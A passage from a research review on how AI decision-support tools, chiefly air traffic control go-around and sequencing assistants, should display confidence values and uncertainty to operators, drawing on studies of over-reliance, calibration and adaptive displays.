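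In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), clinicians estimated the age of fetuses more accurately when they saw an AI's estimate. Nine sonographers and one doctor judged 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with an added explanation that highlighted parts of the image and compared them with earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days with the explanation, but this further improvement could easily be due to chance.

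The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians, from reducing one clinician's error by 7.1 days to increasing another's by 4.6 days. Those who afterwards said the explanations had been helpful tended to be the ones who improved (agreement that the explanations helped had a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

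The explanations may have helped people, as they believed, without improving their understanding of the AI. The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so almost anything that made a clinician follow it more would have reduced their errors. One clinician went from agreeing with 49% of its estimates to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", agreed with it less often, and saw their error rise by 4.4 days. With a less accurate AI, the clinician who found the explanations persuasive might have been the one who did worse.

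Nicolson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which doctors' ratings of how useful explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. The more encouraging result from their own study does not outweigh this, because it included only ten clinicians. In simpler tasks, too, people can feel helped by explanations that don't improve their performance. When Cohen and colleagues gave students explanations of an AI's answers to visual puzzles, the students became more confident, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

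### What a preference is worth

Designers can safely let operators choose between displays that work equally well. In the larger experiment by Marusich and colleagues, for example, participants were about as accurate with a needle as with a pattern of dots.

If one display leads to better decisions, preference should count for less. Dislike is particularly weak evidence against showing uncertainty, because a good confidence value will sometimes make people less comfortable with a decision, as prediction intervals may have done for the ward managers and nurses. Preferences stated after use deserve more weight, because in the fetal age study the clinicians' opinions afterwards were the only sign of who had benefited.

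Large differences between people can also mean that a display is confusing. Nicolson and colleagues suggest looking for formats and training that help clinicians more uniformly before assuming that each one needs a different display. This approach seems better for confidence values too. If half the nurses on a ward misread an interval, teaching them to read it or replacing it would help more than hiding it from those who complain.

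To find out whether a preference is safe to follow, designers would have to test operators with both their preferred display and the alternatives, on cases with known answers. These tests need many cases in which the AI is wrong. If a tool is right 95% of the time, 40 ordinary cases will contain about two errors, too few to show which display helps people catch them. Including 20 errors on purpose would give a better comparison, as long as the designers then weighted the results by how often errors happen in real use.

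## What goes wrong when too little or too much uncertainty is shown?

A screen that marks only highly likely go-arounds is blank most of the time. A controller could take the lack of an alert to mean that the approaching aircraft will land. That is almost certainly true, but mainly because nearly all approaching aircraft land.

### What a missing alert means

Humm and Abate give the SafeOPS model's error rates at two airports. At the first, 10,000 approaches would turn out roughly like this:

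| | Goes around | Lands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,963 | 9,983 |
| Total | 35 | 9,965 | 10,000 |

After an alert, the chance of a go-around rises from 0.35% to about 88% (15 of 17 alerts), so an alert is worth a controller's attention. Without an alert, the chance falls only to about 0.20% (20 of 9,983 approaches). At the second airport, the model catches only 7 or 8 of the 35 go-arounds, so the absence of an alert lowers the chance only to 0.28%.

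Even people who know the tool well can confuse false alerts with missed go-arounds. The model gives eight correct go-around alerts for every false one, but Humm and Abate write that for every eight go-arounds it labels correctly, one approach labelled as a landing will go around. By their own counts, for every eight go-arounds the model catches, it misses about 11 at the first airport and 29 at the second.

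Silence is least informative at the distances where an alert would be most useful. In their 2023 paper, Beller and colleagues give newer results for Munich, where about 28.5 of every 10,000 approaches ended in a go-around:

| Distance from the runway | Go-arounds caught | Go-arounds missed | Chance of a go-around without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 9.7 | 18.8 | 0.19% |
| 4 nautical miles | 6.0 | 22.5 | 0.23% |
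| 6 nautical miles | 2.2 | 26.3 | 0.26% |

At 6 nautical miles, where the controller still has time to change the plan, silence lowers the chance only from 0.285% to 0.26%.

Beller and colleagues did not simulate go-arounds that the tool failed to predict, because they assumed these would be like go-arounds at an airport without the tool. This is true only if controllers stay as watchful as before. In the SafeOPS project's 2022 evaluation, Beller and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a go-around prediction as a prediction that the aircraft will land. The project's poster, however, rates it highly unlikely that controllers will be overconfident that an aircraft will land. This was SafeOPS's own estimate, made before any controller had worked with the tool in live traffic.

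A little complacency could cancel the tool's benefit. Suppose that an alert removes all the danger from a go-around, and that a missed go-around becomes k times as dangerous as before because the controller is less prepared. If the model catches a share r of go-arounds, the total danger falls only when

(1 − r) × k < 1, or k < 1 / (1 − r).

At the first airport, r is 43%, so complacency could make the go-arounds the tool misses up to 75% more dangerous before the tool did net harm. The limit is 27% at the second airport and only 8% for the Munich predictions at 6 nautical miles. The real limits are lower, because no alert removes all the danger.

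### What a lower threshold would cost

A lower threshold would catch more go-arounds. Suppose the model is well calibrated and ten more approaches have an average confidence of 70%. Showing alerts for them would catch 7 more go-arounds and add 3 false alerts, which seems worthwhile. But if the next group of approaches has an average confidence of only 5%, catching another 7 would take 140 alerts, 133 of them false.

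*Predicting airplane go arounds* (Figuet et al., 2020) reports that a different model caught half of all go-arounds while giving false alerts for fewer than 7% of landings. With 35 go-arounds in 10,000 approaches, that could mean almost 700 false alerts for 17 or 18 correct ones. At the 7% limit, about one alert in 40 would be right, and an approach without an alert would still have a 0.19% chance of ending in a go-around. The SafeOPS tool might do better with a lower threshold, but Humm and Abate do not say how many approaches fall into each range of confidence.

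Lowering the threshold therefore has considerable drawbacks as a way to stop controllers from misreading the absence of an alert. Telling them in training that more than half of go-arounds will come without one would have fewer drawbacks.

### Treating a probable output as certain

SafeOPS chose a high threshold so that controllers could treat a predicted go-around as "almost certain". But Humm and Abate, working on the same project, warn that one danger of AI tools is that users may treat a probable output as definite and shift the risk of the decision to the AI.

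The harm from showing too little or too much uncertainty depends on what the operator does next. A controller who believes a false go-around alert wastes a slot or a landing, but a doctor who treats a probable diagnosis as certain may stop looking for the right one.

Screen design can encourage the mistake. A radar screen mostly shows measurements, such as an aircraft's position and height. Existing conflict alerts are calculations from the aircraft's current paths. Controllers in the SafeOPS workshops wanted go-around alerts to match these conflict alerts. This would make go-around alerts easier to recognise, but it would also make a guess based on past flights look like a calculation from current measurements.

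### When the tool is out of its depth or getting worse

A tool can show high confidence because it lacks the information that would lower it. The SafeOPS model uses airport weather reports that come out only every 20 minutes. If the wind shifts just after a report, the model keeps using the old wind data. A confidence percentage might not reveal the problem, because the model would calculate it from the same report. The controller would learn more from a note that the weather data is 18 minutes old.

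One accident investigation found that a cockpit's failure to show clearly that data were unreliable contributed to a crash. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the final report, ice crystals blocked the probes used to measure airspeed, and the flight control system rejected the resulting data. The computers had identified the airspeed inconsistencies, but France's accident investigation bureau, BEA (2012), lists the lack of a clear cockpit display of them among the factors that together explain the accident.

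BEA also names gaps in training, the crew's surprise and their failure to take the stall warning into account, so a better display might not have saved the aircraft. The automation was conventional and produced no probabilities. The accident supports telling operators when a system no longer treats its inputs as reliable, a simpler message than a confidence value.

A gradual decline in a model's performance is harder to notice. Suppose the model at the first SafeOPS airport deteriorated until it caught 5 go-arounds in 10,000 approaches instead of 15, while its alerts stayed equally accurate. Controllers would see fewer alerts, nearly all of them correct, and might conclude that there had been few go-arounds that month. Unannounced go-arounds would rise from 20 to 30, but perhaps nobody would notice, because they would be spread over many shifts and several people.

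Operators may keep relying on a tool even after they notice its errors. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, people's stated trust fell modestly and their reliance fell even less. None of the six formally tested whether people's reliance matched the AI's performance over time.

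When a tool gets worse, its confidence values may also stop matching how often it is right, and having those values makes this kind of decline easier to catch. An operator is unlikely to check for it during a shift, but the employer can check the records, even if the values never appear on the screen.

### Clutter, delay and ignored alarms

Alerts have already competed with each other in air traffic control. Humm and Abate describe an early version of a system that warns when an aircraft is about to enter restricted airspace. It showed too many alerts to controllers who were not handling the aircraft, and labels for neighbouring areas overlapped and became unreadable. The documentation dates from 2009, so later versions may have fixed these problems.

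Operators can miss urgent alerts too. Humm and Abate cite research in which controllers under heavy workload failed to notice the small blinking red label that warns that two aircraft are getting too close. Some versions of that alert assume every aircraft will continue in a straight line, so they raise a false alarm when one is about to level off safely below another. A controller who has seen many false alarms has some reason to pay less attention to the next alert. Hundreds of doubtful go-around alerts on the same screen could make both problems worse.

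Reading a number also takes time. In the simulation by Beller and colleagues, the controller normally cleared the departing aircraft for take-off when the arriving one was 2.7 nautical miles from the runway. At 135 knots, an aircraft takes about 35 seconds to reach that point from 4 nautical miles out. A controller who spends ten seconds working out what "72%" implies has used more than a quarter of that time, and one who waits to see whether the figure rises may run out of time to decide. No one has measured how long controllers would take to interpret the number, and with practice it might be much less than ten seconds.

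Operators who take extra time may still misread the number, as the ward managers and nurses did with prediction intervals. Humm and Abate think operators are also likely to give up on the number and ignore it.

### More digits than the data can support

A precise figure can rest on very few cases. Beller and colleagues report that alerts at 6 nautical miles were correct 90.91% of the time. Their published rates for all three distances fit a test set with 129 go-arounds, a fifth of the total. If they used such a set, the model raised only 11 alerts at 6 nautical miles, 10 of them correct. With so few alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%.

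A controller who saw "91%" could not know that the uncertainty around it covers tens of percentage points. Some of the controllers in the SafeOPS workshops might hold a departure either way, but an operator with a threshold of 85% would treat the figure as good enough to act on. Rounding it to "about 90%" would help only slightly, because the uncertainty is so wide. A grade such as "high" would at least avoid suggesting that someone had measured the tool's accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

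### Confidence that rubs off

A confidence value can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. For *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

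As participants worked with the AI, their average confidence moved closer to 80.4%, and after they went back to working alone it was still closer than it had been at the start. Their accuracy did not change significantly and averaged 64% without the AI's help. The correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy was weak at first (0.17) and close to zero by the last stage (0.03).

The effect on calibration depended on how confident people were at the start. Suppose two people are both right 64% of the time, but one has an average confidence of 72% and the other 92%. If each moves halfway towards the AI's confidence of 80%, the first rises to 76% and becomes more overconfident, while the second falls to 86% and becomes less overconfident. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were like the first person, overconfident but less confident than the AI. In this group, being closer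 to the AI's confidence went with worse calibration.

When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with worse calibration rejected more of its advice, both correct and wrong, and their final answers were less accurate overall. A display meant to help people judge the AI may therefore leave some of them too sure of themselves to use its advice well.

Half of the participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and their confidence moved less towards the AI's than the other participants' did. By the last stage, the gap between their confidence and the AI's average confidence was no longer significantly different from the gap at the start. Many operators don't get such feedback, or get it weeks later.

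An important gap in the experiment is that no group worked with an AI that hid its confidence or was much less confident. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so anything that made them generally surer of themselves would have produced a similar result. Some participants who started above the AI's level came down, which supports the researchers' explanation. The task was also easy to learn and had no serious consequences, and a nurse with 20 years' experience may be harder to influence.

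Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident people with an AI that expresses less confidence. This form of personalisation would be risky because two doctors discussing the same patient could see different figures, at least one of which would be a deliberate misstatement of the tool's accuracy.

### Explanations that discourage checking

People can also become less willing to trust their own correct judgements when an AI's verdict comes with an explanation. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with experience of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another could explore the reasons on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence. Participants answered before using their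 interface and again afterwards.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Appropriate self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Appropriate self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Participants kept about 57% of such answers when they saw only the verdict, compared with 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot.

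Accuracy still rose because the AI was right more often than the participants. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70, so people who used the chatbot did about as well as if they had not checked. In a real security team, the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, and a higher average score could hide that they have largely stopped doing so.

Nguyen and colleagues tested explanations in general, so their study can't show what a useful confidence value would have done. They deliberately separated the AI's confidence from its correctness, so that some wrong verdicts had high confidence and some right ones had low confidence. A well-calibrated value might have helped people hold on to their correct answers, or it might have given them one more reason to agree with the AI. Each group had only about 19 people, and results varied widely from person to person, so the gap between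 the dashboard and the chatbot could also be due to chance.

A much larger experiment found a similar mismatch between feeling informed and judging well. In *Credit where credit is due*, published by Britain's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 adults an algorithm's decisions on five imaginary loan applications. Participants who were told more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident about challenging its decisions but were, on average, worse at judging them.

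The researchers offer two possible reasons. People may overlook the error when they have more to read, or they may check whether the algorithm followed its rule and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. Both could apply to a nurse studying a detailed breakdown of a risk score, though the participants were consumers and the experiment did not test confidence values.

### Hidden from those who need it most

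Personalisation adds the risk that the operators who hide the confidence value are the ones whose decisions it would improve most. For example, an overconfident doctor who hides the value and rejects the AI's correct diagnosis won't see the 95% confidence that might have changed their mind.

Letting operators hide the confidence value could lead to considerably more errors if those who hide it are the ones it would help most. Suppose half the nurses on a ward would hide the value and half would keep it. Seeing it would prevent 4 errors per 100 decisions among those who would hide it, and 1 per 100 among those who would keep it. Showing it to everyone would then prevent an average of 2.5 errors per 100 decisions, while letting each nurse choose would prevent only 0.5.

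These numbers are invented, and the opposite pattern is also possible. Some operators may hide the value because they already know when to doubt the tool, and they would lose little by doing so. The evidence is indirect. The helicopter pilots preferred a display that led them to worse routes, and Li and colleagues found that closer alignment with the AI was associated with better calibration among people who were overconfident and more confident than the AI. But neither experiment let participants choose to hide a confidence value.

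None of the experiments described so far has tested this risk directly. A test would have to ask operators whether they want to see the confidence value, then show it to a random half of those who do and a random half of those who don't, because operators who choose to see it might be more careful anyway.

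## How can a display let users choose what they see and when?

A display can give an operator less to read by hiding the confidence value, showing it in a simpler form, keeping it behind a click, or saving it until after the shift, and each option leaves out something different.

### What each form leaves out

A display could present the go-around tool's estimate of, say, 85% in at least six ways. The ranking by effort below is a rough judgement.

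| Form | Effort to read | What it leaves out | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number: "85%" | Quick to read, slower to interpret | How precise the estimate is | The operator takes it for part of the callsign, or can't tell whether it is high for this task |
| Frequency: "85 of 100 similar approaches" | The most, because it is a sentence | How precise the estimate is | The operator thinks the tool has counted 100 real approaches |
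| Word: "likely" | A glance | Differences within the grade | Two operators take the same word to mean different probabilities |
| Colour grade: amber or red | A glance | Differences within the grade | The operator takes red to mean dangerous rather than probable |
| Trend arrow | A glance | The level itself | The operator treats a rise from 2% to 5% as a warning |
| Threshold alert | A glance, or nothing while it is off | Everything except which side of the threshold the estimate is on | The operator takes a blank screen to mean that the aircraft will land |

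Google PAIR warns that novices may not know whether 80% is high or low in a given context. A 20% chance of a go-around, for example, sounds low but is nearly 60 times the base rate of 0.35%. A word such as "raised" might convey this better than the number.

When a display shows confidence as words or colours, PAIR advises designers to make clear what the user should do at each level. Operators can then act more quickly, but one who weighs the possible errors differently from the designer can't recover the original estimate from the word or colour.

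Frequencies showed some promise in the skin cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues, but participants could take their time reading a sentence about each image. An aircraft's label on a radar screen has room for only a few characters.

### Alarms with more than one level

A graded alarm shows likelihood in two or more levels, such as amber for a possible go-around and red for a very likely one. Its main advantage is that it can include less certain cases without making the top level less reliable.

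The first SafeOPS airport had 17 alerts in 10,000 approaches, 15 of them correct. Suppose again that confidence averages 70% for the next ten approaches and 5% for the 140 after those.

| Approaches included | Correct with a single alert | Correct when red | Correct when amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 17 | 15 of 17 (88%) | 15 of 17 (88%) | No amber alerts |
| Ten more | 22 of 27 (81%) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
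| Another 140 | 29 of 167 (17%) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 14 of 150 (9%) |

If every warning produces the same alert, the controller can't tell the 17 good warnings from the 150 weaker ones. Showing the good ones in red and the weaker ones in amber keeps them distinct, however many amber alerts there are. But 150 amber alerts would still clutter the screen, and controllers would probably learn to ignore them, so the threshold for amber needs as much care as the threshold for red.

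A graded alarm can also serve operators who weigh errors differently. If one operator should act above 10% and another above 90%, an alarm that changes colour at those two points gives both enough information to decide. It is less useful to a third operator, who considers the two kinds of error equally bad and should act above 50%. Suppose 400 cases fall in the amber band between 10% and 90%, with 100 each at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the screen shows the percentages, this operator acts on the 200 cases at 60% and 80% and makes 120 errors. If it shows only the colour, they make 200 errors whether they act on all the cases or none.

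TAPAS, a European project on explaining AI in air traffic management, used a graded display for conflicts between aircraft. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe red bars that marked the more severe conflicts. The bars were based on a score that combined how far the aircraft would breach the required separation and how fast they were approaching each other. Controllers found the conflict alerts very useful, and the researchers concluded that the display should use more colour to catch their attention.

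These bars graded severity, though, and a conflict can be severe but unlikely. A controller used to them might read a red go-around alert as a measure of danger. The smart-home tool for detecting infections, which has three possible answers, comes closer to grading likelihood. Neither project compared its graded display with a single alarm, so neither shows that grading improves decisions.

### Four levels at Alicante

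With progressive disclosure, the same display can serve users who want a glance and those who want the full reasoning. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed example, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant for the control tower at Alicante in Spain. The assistant suggests the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use a single runway.

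The assistant first uses a model trained on past flights to predict how many seconds each arriving aircraft needs to land. An optimisation program then combines these predictions with taxi times and other data, and searches for the order in which the last aircraft finishes using the runway soonest.

The designers based the display on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in general terms and about near things in detail. Earlier researchers had used the theory to arrange information for military commanders in six levels, the last of which took more than an hour to read. The Alicante team shortened the reading times and, after a first session with controllers, removed the unneeded levels, leaving four.

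| Level | Content | Intended reading time | How the controller reaches it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Under 5 seconds | Clicking on a separate section | Before or during operations |
| 2 | Each aircraft's place in the order, and the main reason for a change | Under 10 seconds | The place is on the screen; hovering over it with the mouse brings up the reason | During operations |
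| 3 | The steps and data behind a change | Under 1 minute | Clicking on the aircraft's number in the order | During operations, in calmer moments |
| 4 | A log of every change in the session | 1 to 5 minutes | Clicking on a separate section | Afterwards, for debriefing, training and supervisors' reviews |

The explanations at level 2 are very short. For an aircraft's place in the order, the text is "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. If the order changes because an arriving aircraft has changed speed or a departing one has started its engines, the text gives the new expected time and the aircraft that has moved ahead or behind.

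In the published example, this wording describes what has changed but not why. "Callsign A has slowed down" would be almost as short and easier to check against the radar. The controller has to click through to level 3 to see the steps that led to the change, which is demanding when traffic is heavy.

### Where a confidence value would fit

The published design has no confidence value. The assistant's main uncertainty is about times, so a prediction interval would be more suitable than a single percentage. The assistant could also use the intervals to estimate how likely the suggested order is to hold.

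Suppose two departing aircraft, A and B, each reach the runway within a minute of the predicted time in 95% of cases, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If A is due a minute before B, it will arrive first about 92% of the time. If A is due only 15 seconds before B, this falls to about 64%, even though each prediction is as accurate as before.

One way to spread this information over the four levels would be:

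- **Level 1:** no confidence value, because the overview has to be readable in 5 seconds.
- **Level 2:** a small mark beside any place in the order that may well change, with the interval in the hover text, for example "14:32, give or take a minute".
- **Level 3:** the 64%, with the main source of the doubt, such as an uncertain taxi time.
- **Level 4:** predicted and actual times side by side, so that the tower can check the calibration.

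The mark at level 2 should depend on how much the order matters as well as on confidence. If A and B are due 15 seconds apart, the order is very uncertain, but it may hardly matter which goes first. It matters more if one of them is a heavy aircraft that forces the next to wait longer. Marking every close pair would alert controllers to many changes that don't matter.

The four levels are a plausible design and the reading times are targets, but the available results don't show whether controllers use the levels as intended. Venditti and colleagues report only early sessions with rough prototypes, and planned a final test with a realistic one for later in 2025. HAIKU, the European project behind the assistant, finished on 31 August 2025, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, an entry in a European Commission database of transport research.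 CORDIS's page of the same name lists a second validation report covering all the project's prototypes, but gives no results from it.

### A minimal view for live traffic

A newer proposal has only two levels. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe Agent Mallard, a rules-based program that plans how to keep aircraft apart on predefined routes. During live work, controllers would see the proposed paths, instructions to review and issue, and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions.

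A second view would show how Mallard classified each conflict, which strategy it chose and how it changed the aircraft's plans. Controllers could replay this step by step. Kent and colleagues intend the view mainly for training and review, but controllers could still use it to question a decision.

A confidence value might add little to the live view. Mallard simulates each plan with different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, and accepts only plans that keep aircraft apart in every case. A confidence value based on the share of safe simulations would therefore be 100% for every accepted plan. The remaining doubt is whether the simulations are realistic, which their results can't show.

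The most useful uncertainty message would be that Mallard has found no safe plan. When this happens, the program alerts the controller and falls back on moving the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes. Controllers have reviewed Mallard's logic and found it broadly familiar, but Kent and colleagues have not yet tested either view with them.

### What TAPAS found about explanations

TAPAS tested its displays in realistic simulations with Spanish operational staff. One tool dealt with sectors that would have too many flights the next day, and the other with conflicts up to ten minutes ahead.

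The staff who planned the next day's traffic had time to read, and their tool offered them a lot of detail, including each step the algorithm took to reach its solution. They said they would not consult this much detail in normal operations, though it would probably be useful for training and for certifying the tool. They wanted to see totals first, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected, with a way to trace a solution down to individual flights.

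European flow managers already rely on an algorithm called CASA to allocate delays. They cannot see how it works, but they trust it because it solves the problem. Having more time to read therefore does not necessarily make operators want more explanation.

The conflict tool showed its information in a table, and controllers could hide any column. They called this option very useful. They thought they would mainly need the flights involved, the time to the conflict, how close the aircraft would get to each other, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its original plan.

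The same tool listed possible instructions for each aircraft, ranked by how likely they were to solve the conflict. The controllers preferred to see one solution by default and search for others if they wanted them. Google PAIR describes such a list as a way to show confidence without a number, and thinks it especially useful when confidence is low, because it prompts people to use their own judgement. The list is the nearest TAPAS came to testing a confidence display. The controllers' preference suggests putting the ranking behind a click, though a designer might still show the second option when it is almost as likely to work as the first.

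According to Valle and colleagues, users needed and appreciated explanations during training, but did not look into them much further once they understood how the system worked. Seeing the effect of a proposed solution before deciding seemed more valuable to them than an explanation. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, project coordinator José Manuel Cordero compares the problem to chess, where some moves are self-explanatory and others need a lot of explanation. He argues that past a certain point, users have to trust the underlying logic.

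The researchers relied on questionnaires, observation and debriefings from two three-day exercises, so they learned what users valued in their first days with the tools. They also left detailed explanations out of the conflict tool because they believed controllers would not have time for them. The controllers who said they had enough information had therefore not seen a version with detailed explanations.

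The details that users click to open also have to be useful. Fennedy and colleagues describe another project's test of three methods for explaining predicted take-off delays. Controllers preferred one method but criticised all three for not showing why the chosen factors mattered to their work.

### Early enough to act

The form of a message has to fit the time available. A go-around warning at 4 nautical miles comes about 35 seconds before the controller would normally clear the departing aircraft for take-off, compared with 88 seconds at 6 nautical miles and 141 seconds at 8.

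Under the Alicante targets, a controller could read a level 2 explanation in any of these cases. A level 3 explanation could take up to a minute to read, which is too long at 4 nautical miles and might leave only 28 seconds to decide at 6 nautical miles. A button that shows the full reasoning is therefore of little use when a warning comes late.

Controllers raised a similar problem with CODA, a prototype assistant that can take over routine tasks. In one mode, it announced that it was about to take a task and gave the controller five seconds to object. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers called this "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also suggested letting a controller take a task back until CODA had started on it,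 which would make the exact length of the countdown less important. Only two controllers took part in the workshop, so these figures are a starting point for testing.

CODA also shows a short cue automatically when a task changes hands and gives a fuller reason on request. Veyrié and colleagues chose the content to tell the controller what has changed, which flight it affects, why now, what will happen next and what the controller can do about it, none of which a confidence value such as "85%" conveys on its own.

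### Before or after the operator's own judgement

If operators decide before seeing the AI's prediction, as some radiologists prefer to, it can't influence their first decision, but they may still change their minds afterwards. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Li, Yang and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the AI's view, and it still influenced them. It might have influenced them more if they had seen it first, but researchers would have to assign the order at random to measure the difference.

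If operators decide first and state how sure they are, they can also compare their own confidence with the tool's, which the rule for following an AI requires. The employer can use the record of these first decisions to see how often the tool leads operators to change right answers to wrong ones.

Asking operators for a first opinion adds a step to every case. To save time, it would be better to ask in a random sample of cases, or for a whole category of difficult ones, than to ask only when the tool is unsure, because operators would soon realise that the question itself was a sign of doubt. Asking would add little for go-arounds, because a controller asked about each approach would nearly always answer that the aircraft will land.

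### After the shift

A log takes no attention away from live work, and controllers could use it when they write reports. The log should record the confidence value that was on the screen or available at the time, along with what happened next.

One person's log is rarely enough to judge calibration. A controller who handled 10,000 approaches at the first SafeOPS airport would see about 17 alerts. If two of those alerts were wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to more than 30%. The tower would have to pool the logs of many controllers and tell them the result.

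### Settings, presets and buttons

An adaptable display can offer these choices through a personal setting that the operator saves, a preset that the employer provides for each role, or a button for more detail. The likely users in the table are partly a guess, because none of the aviation projects above reports how often people would use each option over months of work.

| | Personal setting | Role preset | Request button |
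|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Small before a shift, high if the operator changes it in heavy traffic | None | A click or hover each time, plus reading |
| Likely users | People with firm views about the display | Everyone in the role | New users, and others in quiet periods |
| If someone never opens the options or the detail | They keep the default | They see what the preset includes | They never see what is behind the button |

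A personal setting suits lasting preferences, such as which columns to hide. Most SafeOPS controllers showed little interest in configuring their display, so many operators would see whatever the default shows. Settings can also complicate handovers, because a colleague who takes over may expect an alert that the first operator has switched off.

A role preset works best when what users need to see depends more on their task than on individual differences. The display could first show a supervisor at Alicante the log and a tower controller the order of aircraft. But the same preset can't suit two controllers in the same tower who weigh false alarms differently, unless they can adjust it.

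A request button lets users get information when they want it, without preparation, but reading it takes time. A controller who handles 30 aircraft an hour and spends 10 seconds on the hover text for each would spend five minutes of that hour reading. Spending a minute on the level 3 detail for each would take half the hour. The button therefore works only if people use it selectively, and they need some way to tell which cases deserve a closer look.

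If the confidence value is behind the button, operators have little to guide them in choosing which outputs to open. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs a month, 50 of them with low confidence. An operator who opens 100 outputs at random will find about five of the 50. If the first view marks the low-confidence outputs, the operator can open only those 50 and see them all. The exact percentage can stay behind the button, but a sign of low confidence should be visible without a click.

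Warnings about the tool's limits should also appear without users having to ask for them. TAPAS users stopped studying explanations once they understood the system, which is reasonable while the system stays the same. But someone who no longer opens the explanations will miss any notice there that the model has changed or that its weather data is old. Google PAIR gives the example of a running app that, after 6pm, warns users alongside its recommended routes that these don't take street lighting into account.

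## Can a system learn what to show each person?

Settings and request buttons help only the operators who use them. An adaptive display makes the choice automatically, and designers can build one in three ways. They can write rules that change the display with the operator's workload or the phase of the task. They can choose the display based on a measured characteristic of the user, such as a personality trait. Or they can have a program estimate from past decisions which display works best in each situation. Researchers have tried all three with some success, but their tests adapted advice, explanations or screen layout. None varied whether people saw an AI tool's confidence value.

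### Rules that follow the situation

A simple rule might hide the percentage whenever a controller is handling more than six aircraft. Designers can check such a rule before it goes into use, and controllers can learn to expect it.

In *SafeSpect*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested a rule of this kind with a headset display for pilots who inspect buildings with drones. While the autopilot was flying, the display showed the camera picture and the inspection's progress. It switched to a safety view showing the drone's position, heading and nearby obstacles if the GPS signal failed, the battery ran low, a collision threatened or the pilot took over the controls. Fifteen amateur pilots inspected simulated buildings with this display, with a static headset display that showed everything at once, and with an ordinary tablet.

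| | Tablet | Static headset display | Adaptive headset display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (lower is better) | 5.40 | 4.47 | 4.13 |
| Awareness of the situation (higher is better) | 17.5 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| Access to safety information (out of 7) | 3.87 | 5.87 | 5.07 |
| Defects found | 83.2% | 79.3% | 71.7% |

The adaptive display was significantly better than the tablet for workload and awareness, but only the static display was significantly better for access to safety information. The difference between the two headset displays could be due to chance, but the interviews suggest a reason for it. One pilot said of hidden information, "if you don't show it to me, I feel insecure". Another said that you have to trust the system to detect problems.

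Xu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive display did not harm performance. Pilots found the fewest defects with the display that felt easiest to use. The differences between displays were not statistically significant, but a test with 15 people could easily miss a real loss of this size.

The safety view also showed the uncertainty in the drone's position as a disc beneath the drone. The disc faded as uncertainty grew so that it would not block the view of the drone, but this made it hardest for pilots to see when the position was least certain. The disc is the closest any of these tests came to adapting a display of uncertainty, though it concerned a sensor reading and not an AI prediction.

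A rule based on workload needs a way to measure workload. Counting aircraft is easy, but six aircraft in calm weather may be less work than three in a storm. Sensors that record brain activity could track a controller's workload more closely, but they make errors, which matter more if overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded 10% of the time, and a sensor correctly classifies 85% of overloaded minutes and 85% of the others. If the display hides the confidence value whenever the sensor detects overload, then in 1,000 minutes it would hide the value for 85 of the 100 overloaded minutes and 135 of the 900 others. The controller could therefore have used the value for 61% of the time it was hidden.

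The CODA assistant adapts who does a task, not how it displays confidence. Controllers in its workshop wanted a longer countdown before a task changed hands. A percentage disappearing is less serious than a task changing hands, but a controller would still need to know whether a blank space means "busy mode" or "no prediction".

### Models of the user

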